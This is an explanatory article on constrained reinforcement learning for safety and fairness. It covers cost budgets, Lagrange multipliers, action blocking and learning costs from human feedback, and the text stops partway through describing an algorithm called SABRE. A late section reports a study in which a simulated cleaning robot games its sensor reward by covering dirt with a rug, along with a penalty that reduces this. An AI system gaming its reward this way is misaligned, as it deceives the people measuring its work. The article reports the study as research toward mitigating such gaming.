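# Using human feedback to set action constraints in reinforcement learning for safety and fairness

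## Action constraints and where human feedback enters

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings more reward. An action constraint is a restriction on what the agent may do, kept separate from the reward. Designers can sometimes write the constraint themselves, as with a speed limit. Often, though, it depends on whether people would find the behaviour dangerous or unfair, so it has to come from people's judgements of what the agent does.

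If designers reward a delivery robot for each parcel it carries across a crowded square and subtract a little for every second the trip takes, the robot will learn to drive fast and cut close behind people, since nothing in the reward counts against that. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, measured how comfortable people are with a robot at different speeds and distances. They had 32 volunteers each walk towards a robot five times in a hallway 3.2 metres wide and rate their comfort from 1 to 5. The average was 4.04 when the robot drove at 1.4 metres per second, about walking pace, and 3.56 at twice that speed. Ratings also fell sharply once the robot came within about half a metre. The effects are moderate, but most of the volunteers already knew mobile robots, so a random crowd might well be less comfortable.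 A reward for speed ignores this discomfort, and a rule against collisions misses most of it.

### Reward, cost and budget

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position and speed and the positions of people near it. An action is what the agent does next, such as steering left or waiting. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives each action a probability in each state. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run of the policy, and a segment is a contiguous piece of a trajectory.

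The usual way to add a restriction is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It gives the agent a second number alongside the reward. This cost function, $c(s,a)$, measures how unsafe or unfair action $a$ is in state $s$. For the robot, the cost could be 1 each time it passes within half a metre of someone and 0 otherwise. The designer also sets a budget $d$, the largest total cost the agent may run up. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, state the problem in essentially this form:

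$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ is the reward, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the trajectories the policy produces, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards and costs count less. If we ignore the discount and set $d = 0.2$, the robot is allowed an average of one close pass in every five crossings.

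The formula takes $c$ and $d$ as given, but nobody has them for the square. The half-metre figure came from one hallway study, and 0.2 is a guess.

### Removing an action, capping a cost, subtracting a penalty

The most direct way to restrict an agent is to constrain its actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes masking, replacement and projection. With masking, the agent can choose only from a list of allowed actions, which excludes "accelerate" when a child is close to the robot. With replacement, a checker swaps a rejected action for a safe one, such as a full stop. With projection, the checker picks the allowed action nearest to the one the agent proposed, so the robot slows down only as much as it must.

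All of these methods need a test that passes an action only after verifying that it is safe. The test may reject some harmless actions but must never pass a harmful one, which requires a model of the environment that covers everything relevant to safety. Krasowski and colleagues had such a model for an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor stabilisation task. They found that every method they tried kept the agent safe, and that replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. They note that the replacement action could come from a person. A person who blocks actions in real time relies on judgement, which does not prove that the actions they allow are safe.

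If the robot proposes to accelerate and the checker makes it stop, the uneventful outcome results from the stop. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) therefore recommends training the agent's value estimates on the action that reached the environment. Otherwise, the agent credits its own bad proposal with a good result.

The CMDP caps the total expected cost but leaves every action available. Subtracting a penalty from the reward also discourages costly behaviour, but the designer has to find a penalty weight that keeps the agent within budget. Bista sets an exercise with two policies, one that earns 90 at a cost of 12 and another that earns 70 at a cost of 5, with a budget of 8. Under the cap, only the policy that earns 70 is admissible. If the cap is replaced by a penalty of 2 per unit of cost, the policies score 66 and 60, and the agent picks the one that exceeds the budget.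 At a penalty of 3, they score 54 and 55, and it picks the other. The weight therefore has to be above roughly 2.9. If the reward for deliveries later doubles, that threshold doubles too, while the budget can stay at 8.

A hard constraint permits no violations. The standard example is an action that is reliably blocked. A soft constraint permits violations up to a budget, usually measured on average. By these definitions, a fixed penalty is not a constraint, because it sets no limit on violations. Usage varies, though. Krasowski and colleagues classify both penalties and budgets as "soft constraints" because neither comes with a formal guarantee.

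### A limit on the average and a limit on every state

If a CMDP limits a robot to an average of 0.2 close passes per crossing, the robot can pass close to one person every fifth crossing, or to nobody for nineteen crossings and then four people on the twentieth. It can also make all its close passes to people who walk slowly. All of these policies satisfy the constraint because they have the same average.

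Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint, and the main division among them is between limits on an expected value and limits that must hold with probability 1. The strict kind can apply at every step:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi\big] = 1 \quad \text{for every } t,$$

with $\xi$ as the limit for a single step. Now no moment of any crossing may exceed the limit, whoever happens to be nearby. Wachi and colleagues say that such constraints usually earn less reward. They also point to a difference in timing. Algorithms for budgets on the total typically aim to be safe once training has finished, while algorithms for step-by-step limits typically try to be safe during training as well. For a robot that learns among real pedestrians this may matter more than anything else on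 the list.

By Boole's inequality, the probability that a crossing contains at least one close pass is at most the expected number of close passes. An undiscounted budget of 0.2 therefore guarantees that at most 20% of crossings contain any close pass, but it does not determine how bad those crossings are.

*Saute RL* (2022) shows how bad the worst runs can be on a simulated task called Car Goal. One method in the comparison, designed with tail risk in mind, had a mean safety cost of 1.02, and at least 90% of its runs had zero safety cost. Its 99% quantile, the level that only one run in a hundred exceeds, was 39. The agent would therefore seem nearly safe if judged by the mean alone.

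The remedy in *Saute RL* is to put the unspent budget into the state, so that the agent always has its balance in view. Wachi and colleagues give the arithmetic. The balance starts at the full budget, $\eta_0 = \xi$, where $\xi$ now stands for the limit on the whole trajectory. After each step it becomes

$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount on cost. Keeping the total within budget is then the same as never spending more than the balance at any step, which turns a limit on a sum into a limit on each moment. On Car Goal this method brought the mean cost down to 0.22 and both the 90% and 99% quantiles to zero. The mean is still above zero, so a few runs, fewer than one in a hundred, did go wrong. Those figures come from training data, where some failures are to be expected.

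### How training adjusts the multiplier

Most practical methods for CMDPs fold the constraint back into a single score,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, in effect a price on excess cost. Unlike the designer's fixed penalty, it moves. The algorithm improves the policy a little at the current $\lambda$, measures the cost, and then changes $\lambda$ by the rule that *SafeDiSTL* (2026) gives as standard:

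$$\lambda_{k+1} = \big[\lambda_k + \eta_\lambda\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big]_+ .$$

The step size $\eta_\lambda$ controls how fast the multiplier reacts, and the bracket with the plus sign turns any negative result into zero.

In an example with invented numbers, the robot's budget is 0.2 close passes per crossing, the step size is 0.5, and $\lambda$ starts at 1. In the first round the robot averages 2.2 close passes, so $\lambda$ rises to 2.0. The average then improves to 1.2, but $\lambda$ still rises, to 2.5. When the average falls to 0.6, $\lambda$ reaches 2.7. When the robot hits the budget exactly, $\lambda$ stays at 2.7, its highest value so far, and the robot keeps getting more timid. $\lambda$ starts to fall only when the average drops below the budget, and then slowly. By the time it has fallen enough to correct the timidity, the robot may be careless again.

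Stooke and colleagues attribute this to the rule itself. The multiplier adds up past errors, which control engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller swings back and forth around its target. In one of their simulated tasks, cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training. They add two terms to the rule, one that responds to the current excess and one that responds to how fast the excess is changing. They report much smaller swings and the best results to that date on Safety Gym, a set of simulated safety tasks. The improvement may not carry over to other tasks, since *Saute RL* found no significant difference between this method and an ordinary Lagrangian one on its own tasks, even after extensive tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this approach with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates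 for them. Its evidence for reduced oscillation also comes only from simulation.

The starting value of $\lambda$ also matters. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that the agent may violate the constraint while $\lambda$ is too small and may learn too slowly if $\lambda$ starts too large. Either way, the agent can exceed its budget while the multiplier is still settling. That is acceptable in simulation, but a robot in the square needs another safeguard during that time, such as a blocker.

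### Which unknown each kind of feedback fills in

A designer who wants to constrain a robot may lack any of the cost function, the budget, and the set of forbidden actions. People can help specify each of these, but no single kind of feedback specifies all three.

| Feedback | In the square | What it can fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | A supervisor vetoes a move before the robot makes it | The set of forbidden actions |
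| Stopping | A bystander presses the emergency stop | A rough idea of where cost is high |
| Correcting | An operator steers the robot onto a wider path | The cost function, and a replacement action |
| Safe/unsafe labels | A reviewer marks single moves or whole crossings | Forbidden actions from moves; cost function and budget from crossings |
| Comparisons | A reviewer picks the safer of two clips | The cost function, without the budget |
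| Demonstrations | A person drives the robot across | The cost function, and a level of cost that people accept |
| Reports of unfairness | An auditor names two people whom the robot treated too differently | The cost function for unfairness, and how much difference is tolerable |

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, discuss most of these forms, mainly as ways to learn a reward, though they note that the same methods can train a separate safety model. They consider an emergency stop to give too little information to learn from on its own. It suggests no alternative action and does not show which of the last few moves alarmed the person. A correction gives more information because the learner has both the robot's path and the path the person preferred. If the person takes over midway, however, the learner can only estimate what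 the robot would have done.

Reviewers can label single moves or whole crossings. Labels on single moves are easy to learn from, but producing thousands of them is tedious. Labeling a whole crossing is quicker and lets the reviewer see the context, but the learner then has to infer which moment made the crossing unsafe.

Demonstrations have limits, although they seem like the natural choice. Kaufmann and colleagues note that many different rewards can explain the same demonstration, that the person has to be good at the task, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. A demonstration can also be explained by different constraints. If a driver never crosses a flower bed, that may be because crossing it is forbidden or because it is slow.

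*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) derives a constraint indirectly from human takeovers. It fits a reference policy to the actions people took when they intervened, then requires the agent's average action to stay close to that reference. The permitted distance is a fixed multiple of the reference policy's spread, so the agent has more freedom in states where people's interventions vary widely. People therefore set the limit for each state without being asked to specify it. The Lagrange multiplier is also a function of the state rather than a single number.

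### Turning comparisons into numbers

Comparisons need a bridge from "this clip looked safer" to a cost function. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. Kaufmann and colleagues write it for two trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ with scores $R(\tau_1)$ and $R(\tau_2)$:

$$\mathbb{P}(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(\tau_2) - R(\tau_1)\big)}.$$

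If two clips have equal scores, the reviewer picks each one half the time. If one clip's score is higher by 1, the reviewer picks it about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. To learn a cost, one treats it as a negative score, so the reviewer tends to pick the clip with the lower cost. Training then fits the cost function that makes the reviewers' actual choices most probable.

The formula uses only the difference between two clips' costs, so adding 10 to the cost of every clip leaves every probability unchanged. A reviewer who watches two alarming crossings will still pick one as the safer, and that choice does not show that both were unacceptable. Comparisons therefore cannot set the cost budget, and some other source, perhaps a handful of safe/unsafe labels, has to define the limit of acceptable behaviour.

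### Two meanings of fairness

Unfairness can also be a cost, and there are two common ways to define it. Individual fairness requires that similar people be treated similarly. Suppose a lending agent faces two applicants with the same income, debts and repayment record who live on opposite sides of a river. If one has an 80% chance of approval and the other 55%, the agent violates individual fairness. Group fairness requires a chosen statistic to be equal or close across groups. If the rule allows approval rates to differ by five percentage points, an agent that approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another violates group fairness.

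Meeting one requirement does not guarantee the other. The lender could close the gap by approving applicants from the second group according to the first letter of their surname until that group's approval rate also reaches 60%. The two groups' rates would then be equal, but two nearly identical applicants named Abbott and Young could get opposite decisions.

Group fairness and individual fairness also require different human input. For group fairness, someone must choose the groups, the statistic and the permitted gap. A computer can then check for violations, which show up only across many decisions. Individual fairness requires a judgement about who counts as similar to whom, which is hard to specify in advance. A fairness auditor can supply that judgement case by case by objecting to particular pairs.

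### What each kind of study can show

A proof's guarantee applies only if its assumptions hold. Stooke and colleagues observe that convergence proofs for multiplier methods have relied on changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so the policy can violate the constraint many times during training even if the guarantee about the end of training holds. When the constraint comes from human feedback, the proof must also include an assumption about the people who give it, such as that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the guarantee no longer applies if people choose differently.

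A program can simulate the person giving feedback as well as the square. The researcher wrote the true cost function, so they can measure exactly how much the learned one differs from it, and they can repeat the test as often as they like. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that delays and unreliable answers from real people may explain why so many studies use simulated feedback. However, a simulated reviewer makes only the mistakes that somebody programmed.

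Experiments with people can show whether human judgements are steady enough to use and how much work it takes to collect them. Judgements varied considerably in the hallway study, where comfort ratings for trials at 1.4 metres per second had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a five-point scale, roughly twice the difference that doubling the speed made. Most such experiments are small, and the participants know they are in an experiment.

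Training language models on annotators' labels draws on far more real human judgements, and researchers can test whether a constraint learned from those labels changes what a large system does. But unlike a simulator, this setting has no known correct answers to check against. Bista warns that annotators work under time pressure, may prefer an answer because it is longer, and may reward confident wrong answers. If the same kind of annotator, or a model trained on their labels, then judges the finished system, that judge will miss any errors it shares with the original annotators.

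## What a constraint costs in reward

Suppose the delivery robot can cross the square by two routes. The fast route cuts through the crowd, gives a reward of 10 per crossing and has an expected cost of 0.20, or one close pass every five crossings. The slow route follows the edge of the square, gives a reward of 6 and has an expected cost of 0.02. The designer sets the budget at 0.05. Without a budget the robot would always take the fast route, so the constraint reduces the reward per crossing by 10 minus the best permitted policy's average reward.

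### Mixing the routes

Let $p$ be the share of crossings on which the robot takes the fast route. Its expected cost is then $0.02 + 0.18p$ and its expected reward is $6 + 4p$. Reward rises with $p$, so the best policy spends the whole budget:

$$0.02 + 0.18p = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{0.03}{0.18} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad 6 + 4\cdot\frac{1}{6} \approx 6.67.$$

In effect, the robot chooses its route at random before each crossing, taking the fast one with probability 1/6. In an ordinary decision problem this randomness would be unnecessary, because at least one optimal policy is always deterministic. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is no longer true in general once a cost constraint applies. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves,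 for a problem with a single constraint, that some optimal policy is a random mixture of at most two deterministic ones.

The designer could instead ban every action with an expected cost above 0.05. This rules out the fast route, so the robot earns a reward of 6 at an expected cost of 0.02, which is 0.03 under budget. Compared with the mixture, the ban gives up 0.67 in reward per crossing but makes every crossing low-risk. Under the mixture, anyone in the square when the die lands on six faces ten times the risk that people face during other crossings.

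### The multiplier as a price

Switching one crossing from the slow route to the fast one gains 4 in reward and adds 0.18 in cost. The optimal Lagrange multiplier is the ratio of the two:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{10 - 6}{0.20 - 0.02} = \frac{4}{0.18} \approx 22.2.$$

The multiplier measures how much reward the robot gives up per unit of cost avoided. If the designer loosens the budget from 0.05 to 0.06, the robot can take the fast route on two crossings in nine, and its reward rises from 6.67 to 6.89. The gain of 0.22 is the multiplier times the extra 0.01 of budget. Tightening the budget by 0.01 instead lowers the reward by the same amount. If the cost measured unfair treatment rather than close passes, the multiplier would measure the reward given up per unit reduction in unfair treatment.

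The tradeoff between budget and reward applies only to budgets between 0.02 and 0.20. Above 0.20, the robot can always take the fast route, so a larger budget adds no reward and the multiplier is zero. Below 0.02, even the slow route is too dangerous, so no policy satisfies the constraint.

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves a general version of this. A policy that exceeds the budget can earn more reward than the best permitted policy, but the gain is at most the optimal multiplier times the excess. A robot that always takes the fast route exceeds the budget by 0.15, so its gain is at most $22.2 \times 0.15 = 3.33$, which is exactly the difference between 10 and 6.67.

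The same appendix gives an upper bound on the multiplier. For any policy that stays under budget with room to spare, the multiplier is at most the reward that policy gives up, relative to the best permitted policy, divided by the spare room. The slow route gives up 0.67 and has 0.03 to spare, which again comes to 22.2. If the safest available policy only just meets the budget, the spare room is close to zero and the proof no longer rules out a very large multiplier.

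### Why a fixed penalty jumps

A designer can't enforce the limit by subtracting 22.2 times the cost from the reward and training an ordinary agent, because a fixed weight selects one route outright, as it did in Bista's exercise. At a weight of 22, the fast route scores 5.60 and the slow one 5.56, so the robot always takes the fast route and runs up four times the permitted cost. At 22.5 the scores are 5.50 and 5.55, so it always takes the slow one. At the exact weight where the two routes tie, about 22.2, both score 5.56 and so does every mixture of them, so training doesn't favor taking the fast route on one crossing in six over any other share.

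*ReLOAD* (2023) calls this mistake the "Scalarization Fallacy". With a fixed weight, the problem becomes an ordinary one and always has a best policy that is deterministic, while the constrained problem may not have one. A fixed weight does work when the budget is so tight or so loose that either the cost or the reward dominates. In the square, a budget of 0.02 leaves only the slow route, and any weight above 22.2 will select it.

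An adjustable multiplier avoids this difficulty because it keeps changing. Suppose that in each round of training the robot takes whichever route scores better at the current multiplier. A fast round is 0.15 over budget and a slow one is 0.03 under, so the multiplier can stay near 22.2 only if there are five slow rounds for every fast one. The average over training is then the right mixture, but each round uses only one route, so a designer who keeps the latest policy gets a robot that takes the fast route either always or never.

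### When the learned cost is wrong

So far the designer has known the true costs. If the cost function is learned from human feedback, the agent plans with an estimate instead. Let $\hat c$ be the learned cost of the fast route, and suppose the learned cost of the slow route is still correct at 0.02. When $\hat c$ is above the budget, the agent takes the fast route with probability $0.03/(\hat c - 0.02)$.

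| Learned cost of the fast route | Share of fast crossings | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 100% | 10.00 | 0.200 |
| 0.10 | 37.5% | 7.50 | 0.0875 |
| 0.20 (correct) | 16.7% | 6.67 | 0.050 |
| 0.40 | 7.9% | 6.32 | 0.034 |

If the learned cost of the fast route is 0.10, half the true figure, the robot takes that route on 37.5% of crossings and its true average cost is 0.0875, which is 75% over budget. Training would not reveal the overrun, because the policy's learned cost is exactly 0.05. The policy also earns more reward than one that keeps to the true budget, so an engineer comparing the two by reward and learned cost would choose the more dangerous one.

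If the learned cost is 0.40, the robot gives up another 0.35 of reward and brings its true cost down to 0.034, which is safer than the designer asked for. Overestimates occur in experiments where simulated evaluators label behaviour safe or unsafe, and underestimates occur where they compare behaviours.

Underestimating the cost adds more fast crossings than an equally large overestimate removes, so random error in the feedback is enough to break the budget on average. Suppose the learned cost is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.30, so that it is right on average. The robot then takes the fast route on 37.5% of crossings when the learned cost is 0.10 and on 10.7% when it is 0.30, and its true cost averages 0.063.

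A designer who suspects that the learned cost is an underestimate can lower the budget. With a learned cost of 0.10, a budget of 0.033 would bring the true cost back to 0.05. But if the learned cost was correct, the lower budget reduces the reward from 6.67 to 6.30.

The ban is much less sensitive to these errors. It removes the fast route whether the learned cost is 0.10, 0.20 or 0.40, and allows it again only if the estimate falls to 0.05 or below. But if someone's feedback pushes the estimate for the slow route above 0.05, the robot has no permitted route left.

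### Why a budget is easier to state than a weight

A budget of 0.05 allows one close pass in twenty crossings, and residents, the operator and a regulator could debate whether that is too many. Few people would have an opinion about a penalty weight of 22.2, and the right weight depends on the reward and cost of both routes, which may be unknown before training.

Roy and colleagues tested how hard such weights are to find. They were interested in video games, where a character controlled by an agent should reach its goal without behaving strangely. In their test, the character had to look at a marker 90% of the time, and stay off lava and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time each. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent on every combination.

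With only the marker requirement, the agents trained with each of the seven weights met it, and many also did the task well. When the lava requirement was added, 2 of 49 agents met both requirements and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents did. A finer grid or a better search might have found a good combination of weights, but each attempt required training an agent for three million steps.

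Roy and colleagues therefore write each requirement as an indicator cost, which is always 1 or 0, like the robot's cost for a close pass. Averaged over $N$ steps, an indicator is simply the share of steps on which the behaviour occurs:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(s_i,a_i) \le \tilde d, \qquad C(s_i,a_i) \in \{0,1\}.$$

The budget $\tilde d$ is then a frequency between 0 and 1. Ubisoft's summary for game developers, *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a character that may jump at most 10% of the time. Roy and colleagues note that when costs were on an arbitrary scale, earlier researchers had to train an unconstrained agent first to find a sensible range of budgets.

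Indicator costs also suit human feedback, since a reviewer can more easily judge whether a behaviour occurred than how bad it was. But these costs count every occurrence equally. A robot that passes 45 centimetres from someone and one that brushes their sleeve both receive a cost of 1.

Roy and colleagues' agents could handle each requirement on its own, but when the researchers imposed five at once with an ordinary multiplier method, the agent satisfied all five and never learned to reach its goal. The researchers had to add reaching the goal as a further constraint, to be met in 99% of episodes. While the agent falls short of that rate, the weight on the main reward can rise along with the new constraint's multiplier. The agent then reached its goal and met the other requirements too. The method also worked with four requirements on a larger and rougher map, though training there took up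 to 50 million steps.

### Two experiments that vary the weight

The designer of the robot could calculate the whole trade-off because the example has only two routes. Researchers at IBM and their collaborators measured the trade-off on larger problems by training agents with several different weightings of a learned constraint against the reward.

*Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2019) uses contextual bandits, a simpler form of reinforcement learning in which the agent's choice does not affect the situation it meets next. In a first phase, the agent makes choices and a teacher tells it whether each one is allowed. In the second, the agent has no teacher and sees only rewards. It then scores each option as $\sigma$ times the estimated reward plus $(1-\sigma)$ times the learned estimate of permissibility, and picks the option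 with the highest score.

They tested the agent on film recommendations, where the constraint bars some genres for some age groups, and on dosing the blood thinner warfarin. In the warfarin task, the agent earns reward for choosing the correct dose but must give no dose to patients with two particular characteristics. The results below come from agents taught with 100,000 randomly chosen examples. Regret is the average reward the agent missed per choice, so lower is better.

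| Weight on reward ($\sigma$) | Films: regret | Films: violations in 50,000 choices | Warfarin: regret | Warfarin: violations in 20,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.277 | 0 | 0.755 | 143 |
| 0.25 | 0.222 | 5 | 0.525 | 170 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 212 | 0.392 | 4,151 |
| 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 | 0.367 | 4,997 |
| 1 | 0.181 | 27,654 | 0.367 | 5,114 |
| Agent given the exact rules | 0.229 | 0 | 0.526 | 0 |

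For films, the constraint reduces reward only slightly over much of the range, because there are usually enough permitted films that people like. At a weight of 0.25, the agent does about as well as one that was given the rules, with five violations in 50,000 choices. Raising the weight from 0.75 to 1 multiplies the violations by eleven without increasing reward.

The warfarin constraint conflicts directly with the reward because it forbids any dose for patients for whom some dose would earn reward. Violations jump from 170 to 4,151 as the weight rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and beyond that point the agent has more or less stopped following the constraint.

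The weight also does not determine the number of violations. Balakrishnan and colleagues repeated the warfarin test with agents that chose their own teaching examples by Thompson sampling, a method that tries options in proportion to how likely they are to be best. At the same weight of 0.25, violations ranged from 765 to 4,752 depending on the number of examples, and the most violations occurred with 75,000 examples, not with the fewest. A designer who chose 0.25 because it had worked once could not have reliably predicted the number of violations the next time.

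The researchers created these constraints themselves instead of getting them from real parents or doctors. They wrote the genre rules, assigned ages to the film viewers at random in line with census figures, and invented the two patient characteristics. The film ratings and patient records are largely real, so the results give some evidence of how such rules interact with rewards, but they don't reflect the inconsistency of human teachers.

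In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) studied Pac-Man, a video game where choices do have consequences. Eating ghosts earns points, but the constraint is not to eat them. The agent is never told this constraint and has to infer it from 100 demonstration games. The researchers' method uses these games to estimate a reward function that would explain the play.

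The constrained policy, trained on that estimated reward, averaged 1,269 points and 0.03 ghosts per game, while the unconstrained policy, trained on the game's own points, averaged 1,676 points. Avoiding ghosts this way lowers the score by about 400 points, or a quarter. An "orchestrator" then chooses which policy plays at each step, using a weight that sets how much the constraint counts against points.

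The result closely resembles the one for the two routes. At weights up to 0.215 the agent ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. A designer who wanted a moderate number would have had to search for a weight within that gap of 0.005, and might not have found one.

At moderate weights, the orchestrator applied the constraint selectively. Pac-Man can eat ghosts only for a short time after swallowing a special capsule. The orchestrator used the constrained policy during those periods and the points-seeking policy the rest of the time, when no violation was possible. A delivery robot could similarly drive fast whenever the square is empty.

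The demonstrations came from a program that the researchers had trained to avoid ghosts, with 3% of its moves replaced by random ones to imitate human error. Even with such consistent demonstrations, the method overestimated the penalty for eating a ghost. The estimated reward made it about four times as bad as losing the game, while the reward used to train the program made it at most twice as bad. Because the program almost never ate ghosts, its play gave little evidence of how large the penalty was.

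### When a constraint costs little or helps

A constraint costs nothing if it removes only actions that the best policy would never use. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much a person has to know to prune actions in this way. The person needs an estimate $Q_H(s,a)$ of each action's value, meaning the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The estimate may be wrong, but never by more than $\beta$. The rule is to keep the actions whose estimated value is within $2\beta$ of the highest estimate, and to block the rest:

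$$H(s) = \Big\{a : Q_H(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_H(s,a') - 2\beta\Big\}.$$

The best action always remains available. At worst, its estimate is $\beta$ too low and another action's is $\beta$ too high, which puts it $2\beta$ behind, still within the $2\beta$ allowance. A worse action can also remain, but only if its true value is within $4\beta$ of the best. Estimation errors account for $2\beta$ of that margin and the allowance for the other $2\beta$.

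Abel and colleagues state the $4\beta$ bound for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only one action at a time. An agent that made the worst permitted mistake at every step could lose up to $4\beta/(1-\gamma)$ in total, or $400\beta$ with a discount factor of 0.99. The person's estimates therefore must be much more accurate than the stated bound implies.

The rule ranks actions by reward, so it blocks dangerous ones only if the reward already counts the danger. Suppose a supervisor knows the value of each route in the square to within 0.5. The rule would block the slow route, which earns 4 less than the fast one. If the designer instead subtracted 100 from the reward for each close pass, the fast route would be worth $-10$ and the slow one 4, and the rule would block the fast route without losing any reward.

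In experiments by Abel and colleagues, the reward itself penalized breaking the constraint. In Catcher, a simple game resembling Pong, they added a large penalty for moving the paddle above a speed limit. One agent could break the limit and learn from the penalty, while a program blocked every such move by another agent. By the end of 400,000 actions the two performed almost equally well, but the unblocked agent's total reward over the whole period was about five times worse. The constraint spared the blocked agent the penalties that the other incurred while learning. No person took part in the experiment, though, and a speed limit is easy for a program to enforce.

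Restrictions can also speed up learning by leaving fewer actions to try, but the restrictions people suggest may be wrong. *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Theocharous and colleagues, 2022) therefore accepts many suggested restrictions at once and tests them. The method trains a separate learner under each restriction, and usually one with no restriction. Before each episode, it adds each learner's average reward so far to a bonus that is larger for learners that have had fewer turns, and picks the learner with the highest total. All the learners can then learn from the episode.

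The method discards a learner when three conditions hold: its estimates have stopped changing much, another learner earns more reward on average, and a less restricted learner remains. The last condition ensures that a mistaken elimination never permanently rules out a good policy, because the less restricted learner is allowed every action that the discarded one was.

Mu and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks. The gain was largest in a tutoring task with 51 possible exercises, where the restrictions set which exercises a student must master before others. An unrestricted agent needed more than 20 times as many episodes to reach 90% of the best observed reward. It needed 1.5 times as many for film recommendations and 2.7 times as many for landing a spacecraft. In the tutoring task, an agent held to the tightest restriction learned fast but then stayed well below the best reward,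 which shows the danger of trusting a single suggestion.

In a simulation of HIV treatment, every suggested restriction excluded the best policy. Even so, the unrestricted agent needed about 5.5 times as many episodes as the method to reach the 90% mark, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. Poor restrictions may have been useful early on, when the alternative was trying treatments more or less at random.

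In these tests, the researchers used prerequisite graphs, variety rules and previously trained policies to build restrictions that stand in for human advice. More importantly, the method keeps a restriction only as long as it seems to increase reward. It would drop a ban on the fast route because the restricted learner earns 6 and the unrestricted one earns 10. Mu and colleagues therefore distinguish their restrictions from safety constraints, which have to stay in place even when they reduce reward.

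These comparisons all assume that the reward is correct. If it measures the wrong thing, a constraint can improve the outcome people wanted. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a room in which a cleaning robot earns reward for every square that looks clean to a sensor. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. When trained on the sensor reward alone, it covered two pieces of dirt and binned none. Osei then added a fixed penalty for covering dirt and for ending an episode while still carrying dirt. The sensor score stayed at 23, and the robot binned two of a possible four pieces.

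The penalty may not be the only cause of the improvement. The penalised agent also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning. An earlier version lost those demonstrations during training, and its performance fell back towards that of the original agent. The final penalised agent also ended its last run still carrying a piece of dirt, so the penalty reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it. Osei proves that a hard cap on penalised acts would do more. In this room, the increase in the sensor score always equals the number of pieces binned plus the number of penalised acts, so a cap of $K$ acts would guarantee that the robot bins at least the sensor increase minus $K$ in every episode. Osei leaves training an agent under such a cap to future work.

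## Proofs about learning safety constraints from feedback

As the example of the two routes showed, an error in the learned cost can put a robot well over its budget without any sign in training. A proof can rule out such errors as long as its assumptions hold. A full guarantee covers how many questions people must answer (or corrections they must make), how much reward the final policy loses compared with the best safe one, and whether the agent is safe throughout learning or only at the end. Few theorems cover all three. Most hold only with probability $1-\delta$, where the designer chooses $\delta$, because the agent may happen to meet unusual crossings or get unusual answers.

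### Yes-or-no answers about single actions

Suppose the robot can stop or drive on when someone is in front of it. Stopping is always safe. Driving on is safe if the gap is wide enough, but the robot has no information about how wide it must be. Between crossings, an evaluator answers questions such as "With this person 60 centimetres ahead, would driving on have been safe?"

Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, give an algorithm for such answers, called SABRE. It needs one policy that is known to be safe, such as never moving, and a set of candidate safety rules that includes the true one. In the square, the candidates could be all possible minimum gaps. If the evaluator has called 0.9 metres safe and 0.3 metres unsafe, every minimum gap between those two still fits the answers, so the robot may drive on only at 0.9 metres or more.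 SABRE then repeats four steps:

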